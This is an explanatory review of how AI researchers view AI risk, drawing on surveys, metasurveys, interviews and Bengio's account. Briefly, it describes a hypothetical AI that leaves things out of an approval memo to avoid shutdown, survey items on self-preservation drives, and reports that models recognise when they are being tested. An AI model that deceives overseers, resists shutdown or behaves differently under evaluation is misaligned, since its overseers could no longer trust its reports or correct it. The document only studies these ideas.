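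AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer to the general version was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The average was higher, at about 18% in 2024, because a minority gave very high probabilities. Across all versions of the question that year, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

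These researchers were divided on how fast AI should develop. In the same survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if the pace stayed the same. Support for a *much* slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

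AI researchers support more safety research far more widely than they support slowing AI development. In 2024, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research. In 2019, 68% of the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed thought safety deserved higher priority. A campaign to fund safety research would ask for something most respondents say they already favour, while a campaign for a slowdown would have to persuade more of them.

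### How wording changes the answers

In 2023 the forecasts for tasks and occupations, shown in the two columns of the table above, were 69 years apart. They should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to the two versions of the question, so the gap can't come from differences between the two groups.

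Grace and colleagues do not know why the two versions of the question got different answers. Only respondents to the task version had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others first had to forecast when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job such as judge or nanny may have made it harder for them to imagine machines replacing people in every job.

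Changing only the format of the question also had a large effect. Some respondents got a list of probabilities and named the year in which the chance would reach each one. Their answers implied a wait of 17 years for a 50% chance that machines could do every task. Others got a list of years and gave a probability for each, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. Nobody knows which version is better, so a journalist who saw only one could report a wait that is wrong by a factor of two.

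How the answers are combined also affects the forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes treating the questions on tasks and occupations as a single question. On that analysis, the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, which sounds far less imminent than an even chance by 2047.

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote three versions of its question about extinction and again assigned them at random. One group estimated the chance that AI would ever cause extinction or a comparable loss of power. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control the technology, and a third estimated the chance that it would happen within 100 years. The two narrower events are part of the broader one, so they can't be more likely. But the median was 5% for the broad version and 10% for one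 of the narrower versions. Everyone also answered a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes", for which the median was 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, Grace discusses a more alarming result from a study by Karger and colleagues. They told one group the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that she knows of no other study with this result. She adds that somebody who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that respondents who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or slightly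 higher numbers than those who haven't. These points are reasonable, but settling the matter would require trying the "1 in X" version on AI researchers.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, the largest such sample so far, which researchers at University College London conducted in the summer of 2024. One question let respondents name their worries in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. In the article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, writes that the survey "suggests not".

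One person could easily give both this answer and the one AI Impacts got a few months later, when its respondents gave a median of 10%. A motorist asked what worries her about her car may mention the cost of repairs, and still put the chance that she will ever have a serious accident at 10%. AI Impacts also found that its respondents worried more about other things. Shown a list of scenarios in 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

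So Karanam's answer goes too far. An open question records only the worries that come to mind first, while a closed question can get a number from someone who had never thought about the subject. The 3% is probably the better guide to what researchers will discuss over lunch or choose to work on, while the 10% is a better guide to how they would react if someone else raised the subject.

### Who answers

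Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ from those who do not. It could be large in all these surveys, because at least four out of five people did not reply.

| Source | When people answered | Number of people | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
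| O’Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' fourth survey | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% |

Half of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. About a tenth of the people invited replied, so we know that roughly 5% of those invited hold this view. The true figure would be 5% if none of the people who didn't reply agreed, and 95% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the range. This is why the London survey is not the most trustworthy, even though it had the most respondents.

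Grace argues that the bias in her surveys is small. Her team paid people $50, sent many reminders and described the topic in 2023 only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients would not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Her best evidence comes from people who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the survey because of a strong interest in the topic, and their median answer was also 5%.

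Grace is defending her own work, but this last point is hard to dismiss. It rules out the most common suspicion, that worried people flooded the survey and produced the 5% by themselves. People who consider the survey silly may still have stayed away. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't responded. Only 12 answered, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as drawing attention away from existing problems.

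The London team got a lower response rate and, according to Grace, did not report trying to measure non-response bias. It also seems to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the team collected its answers before reasoning models appeared, so some respondents may have changed their minds since. Grace has a competing survey, so her criticisms of the London survey deserve the same caution as her defence of her own.

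Selection can strongly affect a survey's results when people choose to take part because of the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, they answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question about extinction. Their average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but most of the gap is probably due to who attends such an event.

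Choosing whom to invite can also bias a survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that attention to speculative dangers distracts from discrimination, invasions of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Many researchers who study these harms publish at specialist ethics conferences, but AI Impacts did not recruit from any of them. Its survey also reaches too few people at frontier labs, as its team acknowledges, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to influence how companies build the most capable systems, because the survey is most likely to miss the people who build them.

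Smaller, more recent polls are no substitute for larger surveys. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 people who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and 22% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. A month later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is probably the same poll, with those who wanted to stop development added to those who wanted to slow it.

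The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the chance between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number. AI Impacts' medians don't reflect this third view, because its questions called for a number.

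### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that researchers dismiss catastrophic risks partly because they have never come across the arguments. If so, explaining the arguments would be part of the remedy. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew various concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well", and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

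Field found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that its owners can switch off if it misbehaves, and tends to think that others overstate the risks. The other group expects advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group was less familiar with ideas from safety research, so Field suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing this research rather than from disagreeing with it.

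The table shows how familiarity with three ideas correlated with five of the beliefs. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them.

| Belief | Alignment problem | Scalable oversight | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
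| Catastrophic risks are overstated | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.23 |
| We can always turn AIs off | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

These correlations between familiarity and concern are small, although Field calls the link strong. The largest is −0.30, which when squared means that familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for 9% of the variation in whether people think they can always turn AIs off. Going by the p-values in Field's appendix, a correlation in a sample of this size has to reach about 0.22 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only four of the fifteen do. People who knew the concepts were hardly any more likely to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (bottom row), which is the strongest evidence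 here against Field's suggestion.

A few safety specialists may have produced much of the pattern. Ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported Field's study. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them answered the belief questions. Almost all of these seven rejected the idea that we can always turn AIs off, with an average rating of 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for academics. As specialists in AI safety, they also knew the field's vocabulary.

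If the safety researchers rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, on a five-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15. This would be true even if familiarity made no difference among the other 80 or so people, and it would account for half of the strongest result in the table. Field could check this by leaving out the safety researchers and recalculating the correlations.

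The causation could also be reversed, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Researchers may also know an idea without knowing the specialist term for it. Few respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, but 51% agreed with much the same idea, that self-preservation drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

Field's abstract also overstates the experts' ignorance. It says only 21% of them "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but according to the body of the paper, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably many more.

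Even the survey's most reassuring result is ambiguous. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Those views can be consistent, because one can take a danger seriously and still think that others exaggerate it. But quoting only the 77% leaves out a good deal of scepticism. Teaching researchers the concepts may be worthwhile for other reasons, but the survey doesn't suggest that it would persuade many sceptics. The short readings that Field assigned at random barely changed anyone's views.

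### Whether individuals have changed their minds

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, a design known as repeated cross-sections. This design can show that opinion in the field has shifted, but not that any particular person has changed their mind. Suppose that 40 out of 100 researchers are worried one year and 50 are worried the next. It may be that only ten people changed their minds, all becoming worried, or that 30 became worried and 20 stopped worrying. It's also possible that nobody changed their mind, and ten unworried researchers left the field while ten worried students joined it.

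These possibilities have very different implications for someone who wants to persuade researchers. In the first two cases, researchers can change their minds, but in the second they do it so often that someone who has been persuaded may not stay persuaded. In the third, arguments don't change the minds of established researchers, so it would make more sense to talk to students. Planck would have expected the third, and it deserves to be taken seriously because AI has many newcomers.

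Changes to the sample or the questions can also create false trends. AI Impacts went from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023, the same period in which the forecast for tasks came forward by 13 years. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the shift was probably real. The 2019 survey is harder to compare with the others. Some of its respondents had also taken part in 2016, which might have made it possible to follow them over time, but Zhang's team changed many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains.

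Some people have also long suspected that experts always expect human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, leaves open whether the recent shift is a response to evidence or a continuation of this habit. The 2024 forecast of 2042 was 18 years away, which fits the habit. But the 2016 forecast was 45 years away, so the habit can't explain the whole series.

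A panel solves some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. If a member gives a 10% chance of some event in one round and 30% in a later one, we know she changed her estimate and roughly when. However, members drop out, and the ones who stay may follow the news more closely than they otherwise would. A panel also can't show why someone's estimate changed, but it provides the earlier private estimates needed to test whether people become harder to persuade after stating their views publicly.

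In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of what the others said, and answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys 272 experts this way and records how their individual answers changed, but the organisers aimed to produce agreement. Someone who moves towards the group may have learned from it or may dislike standing out, like Deutsch and Gerard's students who repeated a wrong answer.

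Portfolio reports that the median expert in LEAP expects much less AI progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The general public expects even less than the experts on 71% of the forecasts. The experts predict that generative AI will assist with 18% of working hours in the United States in 2030, while the public's median prediction is 10%.

One of LEAP's results caused confusion because of how the Institute worded the question. It asked members to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers criticized it, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. A member could be sure that 23% of her colleagues will report rapid progress in 2030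 and equally sure that they will be wrong. Her answer would be a second-order belief, a prediction of her colleagues' judgments, and readers could infer very little from it about what she expects from AI.

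## Surveys of what researchers think their colleagues believe

Questions like LEAP's, which asked about the panel's future verdict, are a good way to look for norms because norms depend on what people expect of one another. However, LEAP's question was a poor way to find out what experts expect from AI.

In a metasurvey, each person gives an opinion and then predicts how many people in the field share it. If 70% agree with a statement but the average prediction is 30%, many people probably hold a view that they wrongly think is unusual, which would be a sign of pluralistic ignorance.

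### The NLP Community Metasurvey

The fullest example comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran a metasurvey in May and June 2022, which they describe in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023). They took the idea from a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that the received wisdom in a field reflects "what most people think most people think".

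Michael and colleagues sought active researchers, defined as anyone with at least two recent papers at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They advertised on Twitter, Slack and WeChat, emailed the ACL's members, handed out stickers at its conference in Dublin and wrote personally to prolific authors. They promised to give $10 to a charity for each participant. Although 480 people finished the survey, the results cover only the 327 who met the definition, about 5% of the 6,323 eligible researchers.

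Respondents saw 32 statements and said whether they agreed or disagreed with each, strongly or weakly. There was no neutral answer, but they could say that they didn't know enough or that the question made no sense. The percentages below leave those answers out. Respondents then predicted what share of eligible researchers would agree at least weakly, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues replaced each range with its midpoint and averaged the predictions, so even someone who always picked the right range could be off by up to ten percentage points.

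| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing techniques, given enough data and computing power, can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% | +30 |
| NLP researchers should make more use of neighbouring fields, such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | +22 |
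| One of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% | −19 |
| It is unethical to release a system that people can easily use for harm | 59% | 57% | −2 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% | +1 |

### Pluralistic ignorance or poor guessing?

If respondents had no idea what their colleagues thought and always guessed about half, the average prediction would be close to 50% for every statement, and the biggest gaps between predicted and actual agreement would appear where the field was most united. The two biggest gaps in the survey fit this pattern. Almost everyone rejected the claim about scaling up existing techniques, and almost everyone wanted the field to draw more on neighbouring ones, yet the average predictions of agreement were 47% and 53%.

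Michael and colleagues mention this explanation, and their figures support it. On 23 of the 32 statements, the average prediction was closer to 50% than the share who actually agreed was. On the seven where it was further away, the field was almost evenly split, with 41% to 51% agreeing.

The result on neighbouring fields is therefore weaker evidence of pluralistic ignorance than it first appears. Only 11% of respondents predicted that more than 80% would agree, so nearly everyone underestimated the support. But the average respondent still expected a slight majority, whereas pluralistic ignorance requires most people to think they are in the minority.

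Most respondents agreed with the statement about the most-cited systems of 2030, but on average they expected only 42% to agree. Guessing near the middle could bring a prediction down towards 50% but not below it, so respondents must have had some reason to think their colleagues had little faith in linguistics and cognitive science.

Even this doesn't show whether anyone kept quiet or changed their research as a result. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids a topic she thinks is important because she expects hostile reviewers. They also suggest that work drawing on neighbouring fields may be scarce simply because researchers want it but don't know how to do it well. Correcting researchers' beliefs about their colleagues wouldn't help with that.

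In 2022, NLP researchers' average prediction of how many of their colleagues were worried about catastrophe was almost exactly right, so a campaigner who told them that more were worried than they realised would have been wrong, at least on average. Individual predictions were much less accurate. The survey's longer first version, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), reports that predictions across all the statements were off by about 20 points on average, and that people who were completely confident in their predictions did worst. Some of the accuracy on catastrophe probably came from errors that cancelled out. A researcher who thinks that one colleague in ten shares her worry may stay silent, even if the person at the next desk thinks that six in ten do.

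It is also unclear what the 36% were worried about. According to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post by one of the organisers, people interpreted the statement in many ways, and some were thinking of a malfunction that leads to a weapons launch. Michael and colleagues report that others found the idea of an AI starting a nuclear war ridiculous because nobody would give an AI control of the weapons.

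The statement about releasing systems that people can easily misuse comes closest to measuring a norm. It concerns what researchers ought to do, so a prediction of colleagues' answers is a normative expectation. About 59% thought such a release unethical, and the average prediction was 57%. Many researchers therefore knew that a majority disapproved. The survey didn't cover what they would do themselves, and many may refuse to release a system only if a larger majority disapproved.

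### Where the wrong impressions come from

A loud minority can make its views seem more common than they are. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 18% of respondents routinely posted about NLP on Twitter, while another 58% followed the discussion but seldom posted. Twitter users argued about the ACL's restrictions on circulating papers under review, which protect authors' anonymity. The survey found that 63% of respondents supported such restrictions, but on average respondents predicted 51%. Michael and colleagues suggest that people had heard too much from the critics, though guesses near 50% would produce the same average.

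People may also infer their colleagues' opinions from what gets funded. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a survey of about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They predicted that other members would consider risks from AI and other threats to human survival the most promising causes, but members gave higher ratings to global health and animal welfare. AE Studio noticed that the predictions matched the movement's funding better than its opinions. NLP researchers may have made a similar inference in 2022, when a few rich companies were training ever larger models.

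Some of the apparent errors may come from who took the survey. Respondents predicted the views of everyone eligible, but the "true" shares come from the 5% who answered. Twitter was the most common way they had heard about the survey. Of those who answered, 58% were American, compared with 35% of the ACL's members, and 73% worked in academia. This matters for some statements. For example, 82% of the academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of those in industry. Michael and colleagues warn that the result on scaling could have the same problem. The result on neighbouring fields is more reliable, because 68% of the industry respondents also agreed, well above the predicted 53%.

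The answers are also more than four years old and predate ChatGPT by several months. Researchers have since seen what larger models can do, so their opinions on scaling and their beliefs about each other's opinions may have changed a good deal.

### Later surveys

No later metasurvey seems to cover AI researchers in general and a comparable range of topics. The closest is AE Studio's survey of about 125 alignment researchers, run in early 2024 and advertised on two online forums popular with them. Respondents were good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues favoured. But they wrongly thought that the community expected artificial general intelligence within five years, and that it saw work on safety as incompatible with work on making AI more capable.

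AE Studio asked respondents how far they agreed that "the community as a whole" believed something, instead of asking what share of the community believed it. If 60% did, one respondent could reasonably say that the community believed it, while another could say that the community was divided. This makes it hard to tell how large the respondents' errors were.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In May 2024, it asked them when AI systems would have subjective experiences, such as pleasure or pain, and how they thought other researchers would answer. Respondents who gave probabilities for particular years had a median of 25% for 2034, and they tended to think their colleagues expected such systems sooner than the colleagues actually did. Others gave the years by which the probability would reach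 certain levels, and they guessed their colleagues' answers accurately. Because the error appeared with only one question format, it is weak evidence that researchers misjudge what their colleagues believe.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked specialists in AI research and policy what share of citizens would believe, ten years after the first conscious computer, that such computers exist. The specialists guessed that their peers' median answer would be 53.9%. The actual median was 57.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

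### What scientists think their colleagues do

These surveys measure opinions, but norms also depend on beliefs about behaviour. The best-known study of those beliefs, *Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007), used a 2002 survey of biomedical and social scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The survey received 3,247 replies. Its adjusted response rates, 43% for early-career scientists and 52% for mid-career scientists, were far higher than those of any survey of AI researchers described above.

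The Center for Effective Global Action's *How closely do we conform to Merton's norms?* describes a survey that asked scientists how far they agreed with Merton's norms, how far they followed them, and how far other scientists did. Most endorsed the norms, but on average they thought other scientists' behaviour was closer to the opposite. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* lists the opposites as secrecy, judging claims by who makes them, self-interest and dogmatism. Scientists in competitive fields reported more of this behaviour.

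The scientists described their own behaviour as closer to the ideals than a typical colleague's. If everyone had answered accurately, the two descriptions should have matched on average, so the scientists must have flattered themselves, been too harsh on others, or both. Anderson and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent record of what anyone did. The belief that colleagues fall short matters even if it is false, because a scientist who shares her data on condition that others share theirs has a reason to stop once she decides that they don't.

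*Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* compares what researchers think their colleagues do with what scientists reported doing. In every discipline, respondents underestimated how many of their colleagues had posted data or code online. But the survey counted anyone who had *ever* done so, while asking respondents how many colleagues "engage in" the practice, so respondents might reasonably have left out someone who posted one dataset years ago.

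### Does correcting the belief change behaviour?

If people follow a rule because they misjudge what others think, telling them the truth should weaken the rule. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports the best-known field trial of this idea, with young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men privately thought that women should be able to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men like them agreed. The economists told a random selection of the men the true figure. These men were more likely than the others to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied for a job and had an interview.

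Corrections don't always work so well. Universities have often told students that their peers drink less than the students assume, and a Cochrane review of these programmes found effects too small to be of much practical use. Students may already know how much their friends drink, and care more about that than about the campus average. Similarly, a researcher may care more about the opinions of her supervisor and the reviewers of her next paper than about what NLP authors as a whole think.

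Nobody seems to have run such a trial on AI researchers. The metasurvey suggests the effect would depend heavily on the topic. Learning that 82% of the field wants to draw more on neighbouring disciplines might encourage someone to submit a paper she expected reviewers to dislike. The average respondent would have learned nothing new from hearing that 36% consider an AI catastrophe plausible. The 17% figure on scaling could have made a supporter of scaling less willing to speak up, by showing her that she had fewer allies than she thought. An open letter can also reveal hidden agreement, but only among people willing to sign it.

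## Interviews and first-person accounts

Interviews let researchers explain their answers, which surveys rarely do, and raise objections to an argument. But interviews reach far fewer people than surveys, and the interviewer may influence what researchers say. Some well-known researchers have also explained in public why they came to fear AI.

### Ninety-seven conversations before ChatGPT

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 came from a random selection of submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and five from recommendations. Most worked at universities, and their median age was about 30. The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out that November, so the answers are best read as a record of researchers' views at the time.

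Gates asked the researchers what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI that runs a company and has been told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers find it hard to turn wishes like these into a mathematical goal, and may still find it hard when systems are far more capable.

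The second argument was a version of instrumental convergence. Suppose the AI's plans keep failing because people shut it down. Suppose also that it needs their approval, which they give after reading a one-page memo. The AI could do better by leaving things out of the memo, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

Gates's team counted 55 people as accepting the first argument because they called it valid at some point in the conversation. Another 40 never did, and two gave no answer. However, 58 people called it invalid at least once, so at least 18 said both. The small majority in favour therefore depends on this way of counting. If the team had instead counted everyone who ever rejected the argument as a sceptic, there would have been 58 sceptics and at most 37 supporters.

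Many of these researchers seem to have been working out their opinions as they spoke. Thirty said at some point that AI would never be able to do every human job, but nine of them also estimated when it would. A survey would have recorded a single answer from each and hidden how unsettled their views were.

People who rejected the first argument often expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. Others thought companies would find faults by testing systems before release, that designers would choose a better goal, or that a system could be safe without being perfectly aligned. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. The most common objections to the second argument were that designers would avoid goals with this effect, and that people or other AI systems would monitor the system. Seventeen people said they worried more about humans misusing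 AI.

Most of these objections are predictions about what engineers will do, so later events can count for or against them. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, warns that testing before release is becoming harder because AI models increasingly recognise when people are studying them, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* explains. Someone who relied on such testing in 2022 may trust it less now.

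The table shows how opinion varied between some of the subfields, which had 9 to 25 people each. Some people belonged to more than one subfield.

| Subfield | Never accepted the alignment argument | Never accepted the shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 58% | 45% |
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 56% | 44% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 42% |
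| Safety of existing systems and related topics | 18% | 29% |
| Inference | 12% | 22% |

These labels come from people's websites and Google Scholar profiles. When Gates's team used people's own descriptions of their work instead, the share of deep-learning researchers who never accepted the alignment argument rose from 35% to 55%. The scepticism in computer vision and language processing appeared with both sets of labels, as did the sympathy among people who worked on safety.

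Computer-vision researchers were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety. But not knowing the arguments, which Field suggests is why people are sceptical, can't account for all the scepticism, because 40 people had the alignment argument explained to them in person and still never called it valid. People who had heard of AI alignment before were only a little more likely to accept the argument, and 30 of the 55 people who called it valid had never heard of alignment.

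Gates also asked people whether they would work on alignment, and 55 answered. Thirteen were potentially interested, but almost all of them said they would first need to learn more about the subject, or need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined often said that they had other skills and priorities, or that they weren't at the forefront of such research. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems.

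Accepting the alignment argument made little difference to people's interest in alignment work. Among those who answered both questions, 9 of the 37 who had called the argument valid were interested, compared with 4 of the 13 who never had. These numbers are small, and Gates tended not to ask sceptics about alignment work. Still, a researcher can easily agree that a problem is real and think that someone else should solve it. Offering her a project close to her current work would probably do more to recruit her than repeating the argument.

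### Did the conversations change anyone's mind?

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action at work.

The half who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs were not necessarily persuaded by Gates, because the question didn't cover the direction of the change. About 45% of those who had called the alignment argument valid reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some of the others may have come to accept the argument later, while some may have become surer that it was wrong. The new actions are just as hard to interpret, because they could have been anything from reading an article to starting a project. All 12 people who reported one had either turned down alignment work during the interview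 or given no answer about it.

Gates had no control group of similar researchers who weren't interviewed. The interviewees kept reading papers and talking to colleagues for five months, and people are poor judges of what changed their beliefs. The interviewees were also replying to their interviewer, so some may have said yes to be polite.

Of the 58 people with a recorded answer about whether they had changed their minds *during* the interview, 24 (41%) said they had. But Gates sometimes skipped questions to avoid frustrating people, and tended not to ask this one when someone seemed very unlikely to have changed their mind. If nobody else did, the share among all interviewees was 25%.

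One assistant coded most of the answers, with some corrections from Gates, and nobody checked all of the coding. The coding wasn't blind, so what the coders knew about a speaker could have influenced how they read an ambiguous remark. This could have distorted the figures on who accepted each argument, but not the 51% and 15%, which come from people's own yes-or-no answers.

Gates could have measured the effect of the conversations by randomly assigning half the volunteers to discuss AI risk and half to discuss something else, then asking everyone the same questions about AI months later. Without such a comparison, the interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how to change their minds. Gates and Collin Burns later tried written arguments, rather than conversations, on researchers.

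### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for helping develop the neural networks behind today's AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he described how he came to think his own work might be dangerous.

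Yoshua Bengio had known for years the arguments that people could lose control of advanced AI. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that warns of this risk. He understood the argument but went on feeling good about his research, because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that society would benefit greatly from AI long before then.

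When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language struck him more than its errors did. GPT-4 then reasoned even better. As far as he could tell, its designers had mainly used more computing power and more or better data, without any fundamentally new idea. He had also spent two years on a method that might supply some of the reasoning ability such systems lacked. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

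Hinton gave him another reason to worry. People can exchange only about 39 bits of information per second by talking, while computers can share knowledge many orders of magnitude faster. So if engineers discover the principles behind human intelligence, machines that use them should soon surpass us.

By Bengio's account, trying ChatGPT did more to change his mind than reading Russell's book. This makes sense if he had been unconcerned mainly because he expected advanced AI to be far off. Russell had explained why advanced AI could be dangerous, but ChatGPT gave him evidence that it might arrive in his lifetime. Gates's interviews weakly support this explanation. Nobody who thought AI would never be able to do every human job expressed interest in alignment research, though only about five of these people answered the question.

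Bengio also describes something close to cognitive dissonance. He writes that most researchers want to think they do good, so they look for reassuring arguments when someone suggests otherwise. He told TIME in 2023 that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning you had been building a bomb.

But he publicly changed his position within months, even though he had been doing AI research since 1986 and had built his identity around its benefits. If dissonance had been the stronger force, he would have kept his old opinion. His status may have helped, since colleagues can't easily end the career of a professor with a Turing Award, while a doctoral student with the same doubts would have had more to fear.

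Bengio wrote his essay after signing an open letter that called for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. By then he had a public position to explain, and he may have remembered the preceding months as more orderly than they were. He can tell us what he felt, but he may not know exactly what changed his mind. He says cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking, and warns researchers on both sides against tying themselves to a single view.

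He also suggests that some disagreements are about what it means to be cautious. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi discussed whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Szilard recalled that Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative response was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. Researchers could likewise agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe and still disagree about what to do.

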